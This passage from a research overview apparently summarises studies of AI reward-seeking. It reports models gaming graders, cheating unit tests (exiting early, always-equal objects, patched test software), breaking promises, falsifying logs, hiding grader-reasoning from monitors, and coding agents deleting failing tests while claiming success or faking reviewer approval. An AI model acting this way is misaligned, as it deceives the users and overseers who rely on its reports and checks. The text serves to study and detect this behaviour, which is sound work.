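3. Both copies solve the same coding tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses comprehensions.

If $f$ is the use of comprehensions, $G$ the grader and $D$ the other party, the measure is

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

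where the first $R$ is the rate of comprehensions in the copy that believes the grader prefers them, and the second is the rate in the copy that believes the opposite. If 90% of the first copy's programs use comprehensions and 30% of the second copy's do, the gap is 60 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap.

The trials need two parties that disagree, so that the model has to choose between them. In early trials with only one, a model that learned that the grader liked comprehensions might conclude that users liked them too, and write them for the users' sake. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership even adopted a preference that the documents had attributed to European law, reasoning that the leadership would surely endorse the law.

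The documents describe only what each party prefers, never how an AI model responds, so the model has no example to imitate. Højmark and colleagues kept the preferences out of the prompt because GPT-5.5 recognised a prompt containing them as a test and wrote the code that users were said to prefer. A reward-seeker might do the same if it believed the test rewarded loyalty to users.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader instead. The researchers think its training was too weak to overcome the original model's lean towards the grader. That is plausible, since its gaps did move towards the user, but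 it makes the size of a single gap less trustworthy than the change in a gap from one version of a model to another.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for o3, which focused on capability and included no safety training. They tested three style choices on 14 sets of coding tasks: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and whether code catches errors or fails at once. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every combination of style, parties and direction.

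The gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the other party was the user, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little, though they should also have grown if later checkpoints had merely become better at learning from the documents.

The increase was clear on the short Python tasks but smaller and uncertain on a set of agentic programming exercises, where the model works with tools. These exercises are more like a coding agent's normal work. The researchers don't know whether the exercises provoked less reward-seeking or the models recalled the documents less often during them.

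A preference for quotation marks is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one coding task, the agent has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but can't finish the task without it. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. This table shows how often each copy broke its promise, in per cent:

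| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late in the run | 87 | 9 | 78 |

Percentages near 0 or 100 can't move much further, so Højmark and colleagues prefer to measure gaps in log-odds, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$. By that measure, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. They found a similar pattern in a second task, which gives the model an incentive to falsify a log.

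The late checkpoint's rate of 87% was close to its rate before it had seen any documents. Learning that the grader rewards finished tasks barely changed its behaviour, perhaps because it already acted as if that were true. Learning that the grader rewards honesty reduced the broken promises to 9%, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. Some of the reduction may have come from reading so much about honesty, because the early checkpoint broke fewer promises under both conditions. But that wouldn't explain the difference between the late checkpoint's two copies, whose documents discussed honesty equally.

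In one published transcript, the late checkpoint recalls that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasons that unit tests will probably decide the result, makes the promise and uses the forbidden tool. The researchers picked this transcript by hand, but it shows how a test-based grader could influence such a choice.

The most direct evidence about test-based rewards comes from two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat. Their reward depended on unit tests that they were able to edit, and they learned to edit them. Højmark and colleagues measured the average gap for comprehensions against the three other parties:

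| Model | Original, in points | After learning to edit tests |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

The synthetic documents did not mention editing tests. Training that rewarded one way of cheating also made the models more responsive to the kind of loop the grader supposedly preferred, which suggests that they learned more than that one way of cheating. Redwood independently had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to cheat more strongly than Kimi had, which fits the figures.

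The evidence for the rise during ordinary training comes from a single run, and the released o3 went through further training that this experiment doesn't cover. A small gap in another model would also be hard to interpret, because the researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. The main concern for grader designers is that a policy may follow a style rubric or a behaviour monitor only where it believes one applies. Good scores in training would then be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

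### More reasoning about grading

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a related change in models' chains of thought. OpenAI uses *metagaming* to mean reasoning about grading, rewards or oversight that lies outside the task as described. Such reasoning increased during o3's capability training, on both capability and alignment tests. On the alignment tests, statements that a scenario looked like an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples, although the run included no alignment training.

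Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. In the log-falsification task, the share of samples that mentioned oversight rose steadily while reasoning length stayed about the same. The model also began to search its environment for a grader more often, and it used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for its presumed judge. The researchers noticed those terms only through extensive manual review, and a keyword monitor would probably have missed them.

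Thinking about hidden tests can be harmless, or even useful if it leads an agent to handle an unusual input. But in one task that couldn't be completed as described, the late checkpoint considered whether hidden tests would catch the method it had used to get around the requirements. That kind of thinking helps the agent conceal that its patch doesn't do what was asked.

Later training had mixed effects. Between the end of the capability run and the release of o3, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of samples on the impossible coding task. On log falsification, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. On a quiz where a high score would block the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the improvement on log falsification means the model acts well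 for better reasons or has stopped writing its reasons down.

The second possibility is realistic, because models can act on beliefs about a grader without mentioning them. In tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found explicit reasoning about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts from two o3 checkpoints, but final actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So at least 7% of transcripts contained such an action without the explicit reasoning, and an LLM judge that checked only for that reasoning would have missed them.

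Newer models show the same tendency, though less uniformly. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found that metagaming varied widely between datasets and rose slightly overall. In evaluations, it was common on impossible coding tasks but extremely rare in simulated deployment. The tasks with the most obvious graders, which also look most like the model's training, may therefore exaggerate how often it thinks about grading when it works for users.

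### From cheated tests to wider misbehaviour

A model can reason about graders without becoming generally malicious. In the part of the o3 training run that OpenAI studied, successful reward hacking remained very rare. OpenAI also ran two of the evaluations from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) and found no misaligned behaviour.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had studied models that did succeed in cheating. They taught a model about ways to cheat, either through synthetic documents or in its prompt, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks with exploitable graders. The methods included ending the program with a success code before the tests could check anything, returning an object that counted as equal to every expected answer, and altering the test software so that it reported every test as passed. Once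 the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in evaluations unrelated to passing tests, such as ones that checked whether it would disrupt a monitoring system or frame a colleague.

Three measures reduced this spread. The first was to stop the model from cheating, which is the purpose of stricter tests and behaviour monitors. The second was to make safety training varied enough to cover more than ordinary chat. The third, *inoculation prompting*, means telling the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but it no longer learns that doing what it shouldn't earns rewards. Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation prompting as a partial remedy and point to later work in which it still led to undesirable behaviour in new situations.

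Outsiders can't repeat the original experiment, because Anthropic's model and training tasks are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, rebuilt it at the UK's AI Security Institute with four open models and competition problems. They selected problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. Their reward was

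$$R = 4P + F$$

where $F$ is 1 if the model puts its reasoning in the required format, and $P$ is 1 if the format is right and the tests pass. A program that quits before the tests run earns 5, the same as a correct solution. On problems this hard, quitting is far easier.

When the prompt described the cheats and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat under most training settings. This is the reverse of inoculation prompting, since the reward favoured exactly what the prompt had forbidden. When the models knew the cheats only from synthetic documents, the two Olmo models learned to use them and the two GPT-OSS models didn't. Golechha and colleagues trained each Olmo model twice this way and then measured its rates of misaligned behaviour, in per cent:

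| Model and run | Average of six evaluations | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 12.8 | 65 | 4 |
| Olmo 7B, second | 10.0 | 39 | 10 |
| Olmo 32B, first | 6.3 | 25 | 9 |
| Olmo 32B, second | 5.7 | 15 | 15 |

The averages depend heavily on one evaluation, the colleague scenario. Without it, the first run's average would be 2.4%. Misalignment increased significantly in the larger Olmo model relative to a model that had the same training but no opportunity to cheat. The increase was less clear for the smaller model, because its comparison model had also become somewhat more misaligned.

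Golechha and colleagues also found that training on the synthetic documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, increased misalignment in two of the four models. MacDiarmid and colleagues had seen no such effect. Some of the misbehaviour in the replication may therefore come from training on documents about cheating rather than from rewards for it. The open models may also be too small, or too different from Anthropic's, to reproduce the original result in full. The two studies are good evidence that rewarded cheating can spread beyond the task, but they don't establish how often it does.

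A common penalty in reinforcement learning, which discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point, had an unexpected effect. Olmo 32B still learned to cheat when trained with the penalty, but its chain of thought described an honest attempt at the problem. Without the penalty, the model wrote openly about the cheat and behaved worse in the other evaluations. Golechha and colleagues suspect that the model trained with the penalty had memorised the cheat without thinking much about it. If so, the model that was less misaligned overall would also be harder to catch for a judge that relied on its reasoning.

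### Overselling in real coding sessions

All of these experiments use training set-ups or scenarios that researchers designed. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026), a study from the AI research organisation Transluce, instead examines 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. The sessions come from SWE-chat, a public collection, and from Transluce's own work with coding agents.

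Zhang counted two kinds of behaviour. In *overselling*, the agent makes its work look more complete or better tested than it is. In *monitor evasion*, it weakens tests, reviews or other checks without the user's permission. A case was severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going into a live product.

| Source | Severe overselling | Severe monitor evasion |
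|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.8% of 4,788 sessions | 1.9% of 4,990 sessions |
| Transluce's own sessions | 0.1% of 3,627 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

Transluce's announcement gives a rate of around 2% for each behaviour, but that figure holds only for SWE-chat. Across both sources, each rate is roughly 1.1%. The rates differ markedly between the sources, which could be due to the models, the tasks or how people supervised the agents. Zhang warns against comparing models in this data because each handled a different, non-random set of sessions, and the same caution applies to comparing the sources.

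In one session, an agent had to convert a project's integration tests, which check that its parts work together. One test kept failing, so the agent deleted it. The agent acknowledged the deletion in its reasoning, but in its summary it told the user that it had converted the integration tests and put a check mark beside the claim. Other agents falsely reported that a reviewing agent had approved their work. A grader that accepted such claims without checking them would have rewarded the agents.

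An LLM judge classified the sessions using a rubric that Claude Fable drafted and people revised. Zhang took particular care to avoid false alarms in severe cases, so the judge may have missed some of those cases. The judge could also detect overselling only if something in the transcript contradicted the agent's claim, and an agent that never ran the relevant test might leave no such evidence.

OpenAI's monitoring suggests that behaviour of this kind can rise in one setting while falling in another. In simulated ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. But in internal coding work, it more often took actions that a user would strongly object to, although these remained rare. In one case, it changed a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, when the script had just assigned the expected answer. OpenAI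 suspects that the model's greater persistence is part of the reason.

That explanation is still a guess, and Zhang's data can't be used to test it because they record what agents did but not the rewards used in training. The agent that deleted the failing test might have learned to do so from tests it could edit, from a judge that accepted its summaries without checking them, or from human-written examples in its original training data. To find out, a company would have to train two versions of an agent with graders that differ in one layer, then count the sessions in which each one oversold its work.
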